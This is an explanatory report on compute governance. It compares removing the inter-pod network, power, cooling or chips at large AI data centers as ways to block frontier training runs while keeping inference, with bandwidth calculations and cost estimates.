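# Dismantling cluster networks, power and cooling to block large AI training runs

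## Why a large training run needs more than chips

Dismantling an AI cluster means taking apart the equipment that lets thousands of AI chips work as a single machine, while leaving the chips intact. States that agreed to stop large training runs could remove the high-speed network between the chips, or the power and cooling of the largest sites. The remaining small groups of working chips could still run finished models for users, but they could no longer work together to train a new model of the largest kind, or could do so only very slowly.

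AI chips are processors for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. The usual unit for a site's capacity is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Researchers state the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Neither measure accounts for how the chips are connected, which the proposal depends on. The cables, switches and network cards through which chips exchange data are called the interconnect. Inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs, makes light use of the interconnect between groups of chips, while training uses it very heavily because of how a single training step works.

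### One training step

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights, and training adjusts those weights until the model predicts text well. In pre-training, the first and most communication-heavy phase, the chips process text in batches of millions of tokens (fragments of words) and repeat the same steps for each batch. In the forward pass, they run the text through the model to predict each next token. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors, layer by layer, to compute how a small change in each weight would have changed the result. This produces the gradient, a set of corrections with one entry per weight, so it is about as large as the model itself. The chips then apply the corrections and start the next batch with the new weights.

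Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on around 16,000 chips for around two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated from Meta's published figures that one step took about 6.2 seconds. At that pace, two months is roughly 800,000 steps. The gradient is about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

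Those steps have to happen one after another, because each begins with the weights that the last one produced. A developer can use larger batches to take fewer steps, and so exchange gradients less often, but this works only up to what researchers call the critical batch size. Beyond that, Epoch AI explains, adding more text to each batch brings diminishing returns. So the chips need to synchronize often, and how much they have to send each time depends on how the developer has divided the work.

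### Dividing one model among thousands of chips

Data parallelism divides the text. The developer makes many copies of the model, gives each copy a different share of the batch, and lets each carry out its forward and backward pass alone. Before anyone can update the weights, the copies must combine their gradients into one average, and every copy must receive that average. In the Llama run there were 128 copies, each spread over 128 chips, and each copy handled 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. If the copies skipped the exchange, each would drift towards its own set of weights, and the developer would end up with 128 poorly trained models instead of one good one. Over a link of 100 megabytes per second, about what a fast internet connection offers, one uncompressed set of gradients would need more than two hours to cross, and 800,000 such crossings would take about two centuries. (DiLoCo,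 a family of methods in which groups of chips train alone for many steps and synchronize only occasionally, relaxes this requirement a great deal.)

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Each group of chips holds a consecutive block of layers and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the group with the next block. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. If the whole batch moves through together, only one group works at a time. Engineers call this idle time a pipeline bubble and reduce it by splitting the batch into micro-batches, so that different groups can work on different micro-batches at once. For each token, a list of numbers (16,384 in Llama 3.1 405B) crosses the boundary between two groups. Unlike in data parallelism, the traffic therefore depends on the amount of text and the width of the model, not directly on the total number of weights.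 Scher and Thiergart found that this leaves a much narrower gap between training and inference traffic than data parallelism does, and that the width of frontier models grows more slowly than their total size. A network limit that blocks data parallelism by a wide margin may therefore have a smaller margin against a pipeline.

Real training runs mix these methods with others. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64 copies of the model, cut each copy into 8 pipeline stages, and split each stage over 8 chips, for 4,096 chips in all. The split within a stage is tensor parallelism, in which several chips share a single matrix multiplication and must combine results after every one or two multiplications. Exchanging data this often is practical only over the fastest links available. This is the main reason AI chips come in pods, which are groups of dozens to thousands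 of chips joined by very fast links into one working unit.

Inference needs the pod but makes little use of the network beyond it. Generating tokens from a user's prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so there are no gradients to average. A company can run a thousand copies of a model for a thousand groups of users without the copies exchanging any data. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each and found that training sent about 100,000 times as much data between the machines as inference did. The test was far smaller than a frontier cluster, and the machines lacked the fast internal links of a real one, but the difference arises because training sends gradients and inference sends text, which doesn't depend on the size of the test.

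Running one copy of a large model still takes several chips. Llama 3.1 405B at its usual 16-bit precision does not fit into the memory of a server with eight H100s, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that pods of perhaps 128 chips serve such models efficiently. A measure that spares inference must therefore leave groups of about that size intact. Pre-training is also the phase of training that differs most from inference. The forum essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* stresses that in reinforcement learning, a later phase in which a model improves through scored attempts at tasks, a large fraction of the work is itself inference.

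### The layers of a site

The example in this section is a site with 100,000 H100-class chips that draws about 150 megawatts. It is roughly half the size of Colossus, the Memphis cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, in March 2025. It is also close to the scale of frontier developers, who typically used more than 100,000 H100s according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

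The smallest unit is the chip, which has its own 80 gigabytes of memory and a power rating of about 700 watts. Each server holds eight chips along with ordinary processors and network cards, so the example site has 12,500 servers. The servers sit in rows of racks. Inside each server, the chips communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary fast connection. Several servers make up a pod. At 128 chips per pod, as in the Llama run, the site would have about 780 pods.

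The site also needs a network between pods so that it can work as a single machine. Servers plug into leaf switches, which plug into a smaller number of spine switches, so that data can get from any pod to any other in a few hops. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs hundreds of leaf switches and dozens of spine switches, with precisely structured cabling among them. That is far fewer switches than chips, though the cables far outnumber the switches.

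A cluster of this kind also needs constant repair. During 54 days of the Llama run, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. If the example site failed at the same rate per chip, a run using all its chips would stop about every half hour. A working cluster therefore needs spare parts, technicians and software that can resume a run from a saved state as much as it needs switches.

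Electricity reaches the site through a grid connection and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear and distribution units carry it to the racks, with batteries and often generators as backup. At 150 megawatts, the site draws 1.5 kilowatts per chip, about twice the chip's rated power. The extra power runs the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Denser hardware can raise the total, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* gives 200 megawatts as a plausible high-end figure.

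Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans, pumps and chillers have to carry the heat out of the building as fast as the equipment produces it, because an overheating chip slows down and then shuts off. Inference needs power and cooling as much as training does, so removing part of the power or cooling reduces everything the site can do. Removing the network between pods, by contrast, mainly takes away the site's ability to work as one machine.

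The last layer is the fiber that links the site to others. It usually carries far less data than the network inside, which is why developers long put all the chips for a run in one place. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) write in *Pooling Europe's compute* that training the most advanced models required this concentration "until recently", and that distributed training, which uses several data centers to train one model, has matured rapidly since 2023. If that progress goes far enough, breaking up a single site will do less to block a large run than it once would have.

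### From the fixed set to dismantlement

The idea of controlling training through the links between chips began with export controls. In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle concerns ways to exempt products that would otherwise fall under two American export-control categories. Its abstract, copied in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, describes technical mechanisms that could support the aims of such controls. O'Gara and colleagues (including Kulp) credit this paper with the "fixed set", as do Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

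In a fixed set, the chips in a pod can exchange data with each other at high speed but have very little bandwidth to anything outside. O'Gara and colleagues describe a preconfigured set in which each chip is authorized to connect only to the others in its pod. A secure component checks for altered firmware or added chips, and the chips should stop working if it finds either. A buyer could then run models on the pod but would find it hard to combine many pods for a large training run. The authors see a practical difficulty, because chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators need a secure way to replace them in a set that is supposed to be closed.

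A fixed set of this sort has to come from the manufacturer, so it doesn't restrict chips already in use. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed restricting the networking equipment instead of the chip. Their main version uses a device with a physical switch that allows a pod either normal or very low bandwidth. Inspectors and security cameras can check the switch's position without seeing the code, weights or data, but inspectors need access to the building. They rate the feasibility as high, estimate less than two years of development, and note that simply unplugging cables would also work, though it may not be desirable in the long term.

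Later work comes closer to physical removal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists slow cables and physical separation between pods as forms of the fixed set that regulators could introduce fairly quickly. For slow cables, it cites a 2023 document from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. It recommends both measures only alongside other controls, because distributed training keeps lowering the bandwidth that a run needs. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes disconnecting the high-speed cables between racks and installing connections that run at internet speeds. Its author thinks governments could do this securely with a year of lead time, but doubts that it would slow training much by itself.

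Draft international agreements mostly take a different approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would leave large data centers and their chips in place and in private hands, but monitor them. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, would gather chips at declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use or confirm that they are off. If a state persisted in violations, parties could destroy the chips there. The opinion piece *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* goes furthest, calling for getting rid of the advanced chips and the factories that make them.

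Nobody appears to have published a full plan for keeping the chips and dismantling the network, power or cooling around them. The closest argument for doing so is in Scher and Thiergart's discussion of the weaknesses of their own proposal. Operators could lift the proposed limit by changing networking equipment, which would give states an easy exit. Scher and Thiergart see this partly as an advantage, since it might one day become safe to train large models again. But they also compare it to the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement, and conclude that a restriction meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent. Removing equipment from the site is one way to make it more permanent, though how much depends on which parts are removed, who holds them afterwards, and how quickly an operator could obtain and install new ones.

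## Choosing what to remove: network, power, cooling or the chips

A state that wants to end large training runs at the example site, with its 100,000 H100-class chips and 150 megawatts, could remove the network between the pods, the electricity supply, the cooling plant or the chips themselves. Removing any one of these would stop a run, but the options differ in how much they cost and what else they would stop.

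The argument for removing the network is that this would block large training runs but let inference continue, whereas removing power or cooling would close the whole site and merely push its chips into smaller ones. This is mostly right, but the point about smaller sites is less certain because the network equipment can be moved along with the chips.

We can compare the options using one training run, that of Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 32,000 chip-months (16,000 chips for two months). The intact example site could do that much work in about ten days if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, though in practice it would rise somewhat less. Developers have trained larger models since, so the times below are meant for comparing the options, not for predicting how long a frontier run would take.

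### The network between pods

Sarbakysh and Moskvin found a 100,000-fold difference between training and inference traffic in a small test. They also estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. One set of its gradients is about 1.3 terabytes. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much every ten seconds, it needs roughly 270 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. For inference, they assumed a pod of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second, a rate at the high end of published measurements. At two bytes per token, the whole pod needs only 1.4 megabytes per second. The step time and token rate are rough, but even if the estimate were off by a factor of a hundred, training would still need over a thousand times as much bandwidth as inference.

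Inference needs little network bandwidth even when it generates images or video. In the tests, image generation produced the heaviest inference traffic, peaking at around 700 kilobytes per second, while the main training runs averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Inference needs a fast link only when the operator loads a model onto a pod, which happens rarely and sends data in one direction.

Without the network between pods, the example site becomes about 780 separate groups of 128 chips, each of which can serve users as before. The electricity bill would also stay much the same. Epoch AI estimates that at a site with Nvidia's GB200 systems, which put 72 newer chips in one rack, the switches, management machines and other equipment outside the servers take about 9 percent of the power at peak.

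Each pod can also still train models, since nothing inside it has changed. A single pod would need about 21 years to repeat the Llama run, but it could train a small model from scratch in far less time, or fine-tune a large one (adjust a finished model with a little more training). Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use a significant share of their chips for experiments rather than final training runs, and many of those experiments would presumably fit into a pod.

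Some kinds of training also need less traffic between pods, including reinforcement learning and LoRA, which trains only a small fraction of a model's weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither and leave open whether a network limit would stop them. Removing the network therefore blocks pre-training while allowing inference, but it may not block all training. It still separates training from inference much better than any other option.

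A state could also remove only part of the network. It could take out the spine switches and leave the groups under each leaf switch connected, or it could replace the fast cables with slow ones. Inference needs so little of the network that these changes would hurt large training runs long before they hurt users. This is probably why the idea is popular in the literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing AI agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or latency (the delay before data arrives).

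### Electricity

Removing a site's entire power supply stops both training and inference, leaving the chips in place but idle. Disconnecting the site from the grid isn't enough, because large sites have backup generators and some have gas turbines that can power the site permanently. These would have to be removed along with the transformers and switchgear.

Targeting power has one clear advantage, which is certainty. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime in which inspectors monitor what chips are doing and operators switch off any hardware the inspectors can't verify. As a last resort, operators shut down the whole facility. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if every subtler method fails, because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point. Nobody has to understand the code or measure any traffic. But a state can arrange this kind of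 shutdown with a switch and someone to guard it, without dismantling the substation.

#### Cutting the allowance

A state could reduce how much power the site may draw instead of removing the supply. If an agreement cut the example site from 150 megawatts to 15, about 10,000 chips could run at full speed, still connected by their fast network. They could repeat the Llama run in a little over three months. The operator would decide how to use the remaining power, and an operator determined to train would stop serving users before it stopped training.

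Cutting power further slows training more, but it reduces inference capacity at the same rate. At 1.5 megawatts, the site could run 1,000 chips. The Llama run would take 32 months, and the site would lose 99 percent of its inference capacity. Splitting the site into pods slows the run even more and leaves nearly all of the inference capacity.

Cutting a site's power may also reduce its computing by less than expected. Chips generally do more work per watt at lower speeds, so an operator left with half the power could get more computing by running all the chips slowly than by running half of them at full speed. A power limit does cap a site's total computing, which a network limit does not, so it could be a useful addition to network removal, especially against reinforcement learning, but it is a poor substitute.

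#### Where the chips go

The effect of a full removal depends on whether the owner may move the chips. If an agreement tracks every chip and forbids transfers, the chips stay idle, and the measure amounts to closing the site. If the owner may move them, they need 150 megawatts of power elsewhere. That much spare power can be hard to find, so removal could delay their use for some time as well as disperse them.

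More importantly, the phrase overstates what the measure achieves. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a 10-megawatt site holds about 6,700 chips, so the example site's chips would fill fifteen such sites. (Koopmanschap and Barten put the capacity higher, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents.) An owner who loses a substation can still pack up the switches and cables along with the servers. With its own fast network, one site of 6,700 chips could repeat the Llama run in about five months.

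Removing power is an indirect way of removing a network. Fifteen sites in different towns can't exchange gradients as quickly as one site can, so dispersal favors inference over the largest training runs. But the group of chips at each site is still about fifty times the size of a 128-chip pod, and the owner can improve the fiber between sites. To make the groups as small as the pods through power alone, an agreement would have to limit each site to about 200 kilowatts.

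Dispersal also makes inspection harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips jointly carry out a large run, so states may need to monitor even fairly small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to become intractable as those facilities shrink. Their regime depends on bringing chips together at monitored sites, and removing power from the largest sites would disperse them.

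According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Epoch's public map covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A measure that reached only those sites would miss more than half of the total, though some of the rest may be in large sites that Epoch hasn't mapped yet.

### Cooling

Removing all the cooling soon stops every chip, just as removing all the power does, and the owner has the same reason to move the chips.

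Partial removal works less well for cooling than for power, because a site's cooling needs depend on the weather. Epoch AI estimates that at peak, a site draws about 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment alone. An Epoch AI cost model uses a factor of only 1.14 for the yearly average. The two figures come from different sources and include some electrical losses as well as cooling, but they suggest that much of the cooling plant is there for the hottest days. A site that lost a third of its chillers might run at full capacity for most of the winter. The operator could also rent chillers or draw water from a nearby river. A limit on electricity stays the same all year, and an inspector can check it by reading a meter.

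Cooling affects where the chips can go. Ordinary H100 servers can be air-cooled, so many existing data centers could take them. A GB200 rack produces so much heat that it needs liquid cooling, which fewer buildings have. Removing the cooling from large sites with the newest hardware might therefore keep chips idle longer than it would at the example site.

The other advantage of removing cooling equipment is that outsiders can see that it's gone. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that Epoch AI finds large data centers and estimates their capacity largely by identifying chillers and cooling towers in satellite images. Such images would show that chillers had been removed from a roof, but not that a network switch was missing. This helps with verification, but it doesn't make the measure any more selective.

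### The chips

A state can remove chips without destroying them by storing them in a sealed warehouse. This prevents dispersal and lets the state bring the chips back if the agreement ends. It stops inference as completely as cutting the power does. There is also a serious argument for the more drastic option of destroying the chips.

Removing anything other than the chips leaves the scarcest component in working order. Switches, chillers and transformers come from a wider range of manufacturers, and a state that changed its mind could install new ones. New chips depend on very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates their packaging, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth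 memory. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider it infeasible today to build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. If the existing chips were gone, inspectors could therefore concentrate on a handful of known factories. The destroyed chips also could not be used for distributed training.

This argument depends on states also controlling the chip factories. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, or nearly $1.2 billion per day. The computing equipment at the example site would cost around $5 billion new, a little over four days of those sales. If production continued, an owner could replace destroyed H100s with better chips and end up with more capacity than before.

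The owner might have to wait. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear agreements for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia evidently expects memory to be scarce. But a waiting list is a much weaker barrier than a closed factory, and a government could probably get priority.

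The main argument against destroying the chips is that it would also end their other uses. People would lose the models they already use, and researchers would lose chips for work unrelated to AI models, such as weather simulation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that letting permitted work continue increases the political will for an agreement. If they are right, fewer governments will be willing to sign up to a measure that ends permitted work along with forbidden work.

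Hidden chips are another difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and calculate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A million would fill ten sites the size of the example. If a rival turned out to have kept some chips, a state that had destroyed its declared chips could not respond quickly. It could at least rebuild if it had kept them intact in pods. But being able to rebuild also makes dismantling less secure, so the choice depends on whether a state worries more about the agreement collapsing or about having no chips when it does.

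Destroying only some of the chips doesn't solve much. If a state destroyed nine in ten at the example site, the operator could train on the remaining 10,000 just as it could under a 15-megawatt power allowance. The loss would be permanent, and the operator would still choose what to run on the rest.

### What each option costs

A cost model by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, gives a way to price the equipment. They multiply the price of a chip by 1.64 to include the rest of the server, and the result by 1.23 to include the network between servers. At $25,000 per chip, the example site comes out as follows:

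- 100,000 chips cost $2.5 billion.
- The servers, including the chips, cost 1.64 × $2.5 billion = $4.1 billion.
- The network adds 0.23 × $4.1 billion, or about $0.9 billion, for a total of about $5 billion.

Neither factor comes from a measured cluster of this size. The 1.64 is an average for three older Nvidia chips, the P100, V100 and A100. The 1.23 is 1 divided by 0.81, based on an estimate that the network makes up 19 percent of a cluster's cost. Cottier and colleagues also give 20 percent for clusters with 4,096 chips or more, which need a third layer of switches. They report one expert's range of 10 to 20 percent for A100 clusters. The example site's network would cost about $0.5 billion at 10 percent and about $1 billion at 20 percent.

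Newer figures fit reasonably well. Wrobel reports in *Amid scandal, Nvidia’s Israel networking business tops $21 billion as revenue doubles* that Nvidia's networking revenue passed $21 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That is about a fifth of its data-center revenue. The comparison isn't exact, because Nvidia's networking sales include the NVLink equipment inside pods and leave out the switches or cables that many buyers get from other companies.

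*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) includes a cost breakdown for GB200 sites by the investment firm Bernstein. Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs around $35 billion, including the building and its power supply, with 39 percent of that going to the main AI chips and 13 percent to networking. At the same cost per megawatt, a 150-megawatt site would spend about $0.7 billion on the network and $2 billion on the chips, though it would do more computing than the example site with the same power. Nvidia's estimate of the total is much higher, at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

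The $0.9 billion is probably an upper estimate of what a state would need to remove. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the server price covers the links between the eight chips inside a server. A pod of 128 chips joins sixteen servers, so some of the leaf switches, network cards and cables counted in the $0.9 billion would have to stay. The removed equipment would also keep some value, because the owner could store it or sell it for other uses.

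#### Buildings, power and cooling

The model from Cottier and colleagues leaves out the building and its power and cooling equipment. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts their cost in the United States at about $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion for the example site. Its figures for China work out to $6 million per megawatt, which would be $0.9 billion for a site of the same size.

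Epoch AI's estimates give a similar sum. It puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion goes to the building, power, cooling, labor and land rather than computing equipment. Since a site needs extra power for cooling and other overheads, the cost per gigawatt of total power is closer to $30 billion. If the shares stay the same, everything except the computing equipment would cost about $1.4 billion at a site with 150 megawatts of total power.

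Only part of this is equipment that a state would remove. In Bernstein's breakdown, generators and turbines account for about 6 percent of a site's cost, transformers for 5 percent and backup power units for 4 percent, together about $0.8 billion at the example site's size. Cooling accounts for only 4 percent, or about $0.2 billion, so it is far cheaper to remove than the power equipment, the network or the chips.

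#### What equipment prices leave out

That low price is misleading, because a site without cooling produces nothing. In Epoch AI's cost model, owning and running a large AI data center costs $8.5 million per year for each megawatt of computing equipment. The example site has about 107 megawatts of such equipment, so the site would cost about $0.9 billion per year. An owner who expected at least to break even must have valued the output at that much or more. The estimate rises to about $1.4 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to about $0.75 billion if it lasts seven. Switching the site off saves the owner little, because electricity is only about 7 percent of the cost under the model's assumptions.

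Removing the network loses much less output. The pods keep serving users, and the chips that used to train large models can serve users too if there is demand. The owner loses the large training runs, which may have been the reason for building the site, but the agreement is meant to end those runs. If we count only equipment and lost output, removing the cooling becomes more expensive than removing the network within about a year.

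Removing power or cooling also takes away most of the value of the building, which was designed for very dense computing and cost its owner $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. If the owner is allowed to move the chips, it needs space for them elsewhere. Building that space would cost about as much as the first site did, though renting could be cheaper. The owner would also have to remove, transport and reconnect 12,500 servers, and nobody seems to have published a price for that work.

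Destroying the chips would cost $2.5 billion in equipment, or closer to $4.1 billion if the servers have no other use, which is more than four times the cost of the network. Adding the yearly loss of output to this would count the same loss twice, because the price of a chip already reflects the output its buyer expects. The building would keep its power and cooling and could hold ordinary servers. At $25,000 per chip, destroying all 20.2 million frontier chips in the world would mean a loss of about $500 billion, though actual chips vary a great deal in price and age.

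Destroying old chips costs far less than destroying new ones. Cottier and colleagues assume that AI hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year, because newer hardware does more for the same money. At that rate, the example site's chips would be worth less than $1 billion after three years. Chips sealed in a warehouse would lose 80 percent of their value in five years, so storing them that long would cost the owner nearly as much as destroying them, although the state could still use the chips. If an agreement also stopped the production of better chips, the old ones would hold their value for longer, and both storing and destroying them would cost more.

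Overall, removing the network is the best way to stop large pre-training runs while keeping existing models available. Removing power is better suited to an emergency stop or an extra limit on a site's computing. Removing cooling has little advantage over removing power, except that it is visible. Destroying the chips makes sense mainly for states that also control chip production and are willing to give up inference. The table uses prices for new equipment at the example site.

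| Option | Selectivity | Effect of partial removal | Value of equipment removed | Further costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network between pods | High for pre-training, doubtful for reinforcement learning, none for training inside a pod | Slows large training runs first | $0.5–1 billion, less the parts that stay in pods | Slower links to install; little lost inference |
| Power supply | None at the site; limited if the chips move, since distance separates the new groups | Shrinks training and inference together | About $0.8 billion | At least $0.9 billion per year in lost output until the chips run elsewhere; stranded building; moving and rehousing the chips |
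| Cooling | Same as for power | Shrinks both, but less in cold weather | About $0.2 billion | Same as for power |
| Chips, by destruction | None | Shrinks both permanently, unless new chips arrive | $2.5 billion, or $4.1 billion with the servers | Loss of inference and other uses beyond what the equipment price reflects |

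## Setting how many chips stay connected and how much data may pass between groups

A state that removes the network between pods has to set the pod size, which is how many chips keep their fast links to each other, and the inter-pod bandwidth, which is the rate at which data can pass between one pod and anything outside it. Even a dismantled site needs some bandwidth, because users' prompts have to reach the chips and the answers have to get back to them.

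A small pod size limits what one pod can train alone, but it hardly matters if pods can exchange data quickly. Low bandwidth between pods stops many of them from training one model together, though it has no effect on training inside a single pod. Allowing inference favors raising both limits, since a pod has to be large enough to run a big model efficiently and its link has to be fast enough to carry the text.

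### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart worked out example values for both limits in November 2024, using Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B. They aimed to make a forbidden run take about 100 times as long, not to make it impossible. At that rate, Llama's two months of training would take more than 16 years.

The pod size is set at 128 H100s, the number Meta used to hold one copy of the model during most of its training. This is only a guess at what inference needs. There is little public data about large inference clusters, so it is uncertain how much more efficiently 128 chips serve users than the ten or so with just enough memory to hold the model.

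For the bandwidth, they compared a low estimate of what training needs with a high estimate of what inference needs. (Below, GB/s, MB/s and KB/s are gigabytes, megabytes and kilobytes per second. Gb/s and Mb/s count bits, and eight bits make a byte.)

In data-parallel training, each pod must send and receive 812 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s in each direction. The usual methods of combining gradients send more, so 131 GB/s is a minimum for ordinary training.

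The estimate for inference takes a few more steps:

- Meta reported that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens of users' prompts per second.
- A pod of 128 chips has eight times as many, so it could read about 40,000 tokens per second.
- The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them.
- 40,000 tokens at 17 bits each is 680,000 bits per second, or 85 KB/s.

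Models write answers more slowly than they read prompts. At Meta's rate of about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, a pod would send out only 17 KB/s. As a check, Scher and Thiergart calculated how much text a pod took in during training, which was 45 KB/s. Both rates are below 85 KB/s, so that figure is cautious for this model. Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times 85 KB/s.

A limit can't rely on that whole gap, because a developer subject to the limit would use methods that need less communication. Scher and Thiergart allowed for two. With DiLoCo, pods could synchronize once every 100 steps instead of at every step. Developers can also compress gradients, and one method, CocktailSGD, had shrunk them 117-fold without harming the results. Counting each method as a saving of about 100-fold gives a combined allowance of 10,000-fold, which lowers the required bandwidth from 131 GB/s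 to 13.1 MB/s.

The allowance is rough because the DiLoCo results came mostly from models with about a billion weights or fewer, and the compression result came from fine-tuning, not pre-training. Nobody had shown that the two savings would multiply in full on a model the size of Llama. Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment a large source of error, but it is a conservative one unless distributed training improves further.

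They suggested a limit of 1 Mb/s in each direction, which is 125 KB/s. The table compares it with the traffic of one pod.

| Activity of a 128-chip pod | Rate needed | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training | 131 GB/s each way | About 1,000,000 |
| Distributed training, after the 10,000-fold allowance | 13.1 MB/s each way | About 105 |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB/s in | 0.7 |
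| Inference, writing answers | 17 KB/s out | 0.1 |

The limit on data passing between groups can't be set much lower, because reading prompts already uses about two thirds of it. If distributed training needed a tenth as much data transfer, the same limit would slow a run only about tenfold.

Separate limits on incoming and outgoing data would help. Scher and Thiergart recommend this but don't suggest specific limits. A pod used for training has to send out as much data as it takes in, while a pod that serves users sends out very little. With an outgoing limit of 20 KB/s, Llama's answers could still leave the pod, but the distributed training run would take about 650 times as long instead of 105 times.

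#### Splitting the model by layers

The calculation so far covers data parallelism. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data between pods, so Scher and Thiergart also checked whether 128 pods could train a model with it at 125 KB/s. They assumed an unusually narrow model, with 5,000 numbers per token at each boundary between pods instead of Llama's 16,384.

At 16 bits per number, one token takes 80,000 bits, so a link of one million bits per second could carry 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression. The Llama run processed about 2.6 million tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times the compressed rate. The limit therefore blocks this kind of pipeline by a wider margin than it blocks distributed data parallelism. The margin would shrink if developers learned to compress activations much further.

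### Loading a model through a slow link

At 125 KB/s, loading Llama's 812 GB of weights into a pod would take 6.5 million seconds, or about 75 days. One uncompressed set of gradients would take just as long. A link fast enough to load models is therefore also fast enough for training, unless something restricts when the operator can use it or which way data can flow.

Scher and Thiergart's physical switch would solve this by allowing high bandwidth occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, a common speed for links inside AI data centers, the model would load in about 16 seconds. But if data could also leave the pods during that time, the pods could synchronize with each other. At Llama's pace, they would have trained separately for about 28,000 steps in those 48 hours, far more than the few hundred that DiLoCo experiments have typically used. Synchronizing so rarely would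 be much less useful for training, but there is no good reason to allow it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest closing this gap with a server that the inspecting side trusts. The operator first copies the weights to that server, which passes them to the pod once inspectors confirm that the pod may have them. Loading a model only sends data into the pod, so the fast mode never has to allow any out.

If a dismantled site has no fast link left to switch on, staff could bring the weights into the pod on storage drives, since a few ordinary drives can hold a model of this size. This would be slower than switching on a link but would still take far less than 75 days. Inspectors would have to check that drives leaving the site carried no weights or gradients.

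### Which links the limit has to cover

An AI server usually connects to more than one network. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on data bottlenecks in inference, describes a standard Nvidia design in which each of a server's eight chips has its own 400 Gb/s network card for exchanging data with other servers. A separate card connects the server to stored data at up to 400 Gb/s.

If the example site used this design, each pod of sixteen servers would have up to 800 GB/s of storage bandwidth, six times what ordinary training of Llama needs. Removing the network between the chips while leaving shared storage at full speed would therefore achieve little, because one pod can read data that another writes to storage. The limit has to apply to the total traffic crossing each pod's boundary.

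That complicates inference, because operators use the storage network to load models and to save and fetch the KV cache, the model's working notes on long conversations. *DualPath* describes how AI agents use these saved notes so heavily in long tasks that storage bandwidth becomes a bottleneck. Scher and Thiergart counted only input and output text. To keep such services fast, each pod would need its own storage inside the boundary. The state would have to buy or rearrange some equipment as well as remove some, and the operator would lose some flexibility because a conversation that began in one pod couldn't easily continue in another.

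### Testing the limit on a newer model

Inference has become much faster since 2024. In the Llama example, each chip read about 310 tokens per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, assumes 10,000. That produces 1.4 MB/s per pod, more than eleven times the 1 Mb/s limit. A state that adopted the 2024 limit today could end up severely restricting inference.

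Under these assumptions, a limit high enough for inference is too high to slow R1's training run a hundredfold. By the same method as for Llama, R1's 1.34 TB of gradients every ten seconds comes to 134 GB/s each way, or 13.4 MB/s after the 10,000-fold allowance. Slowing the run a hundredfold would require a limit of 134 KB/s, less than a tenth of what inference needs. A limit just high enough for inference would slow the run only about ninefold.

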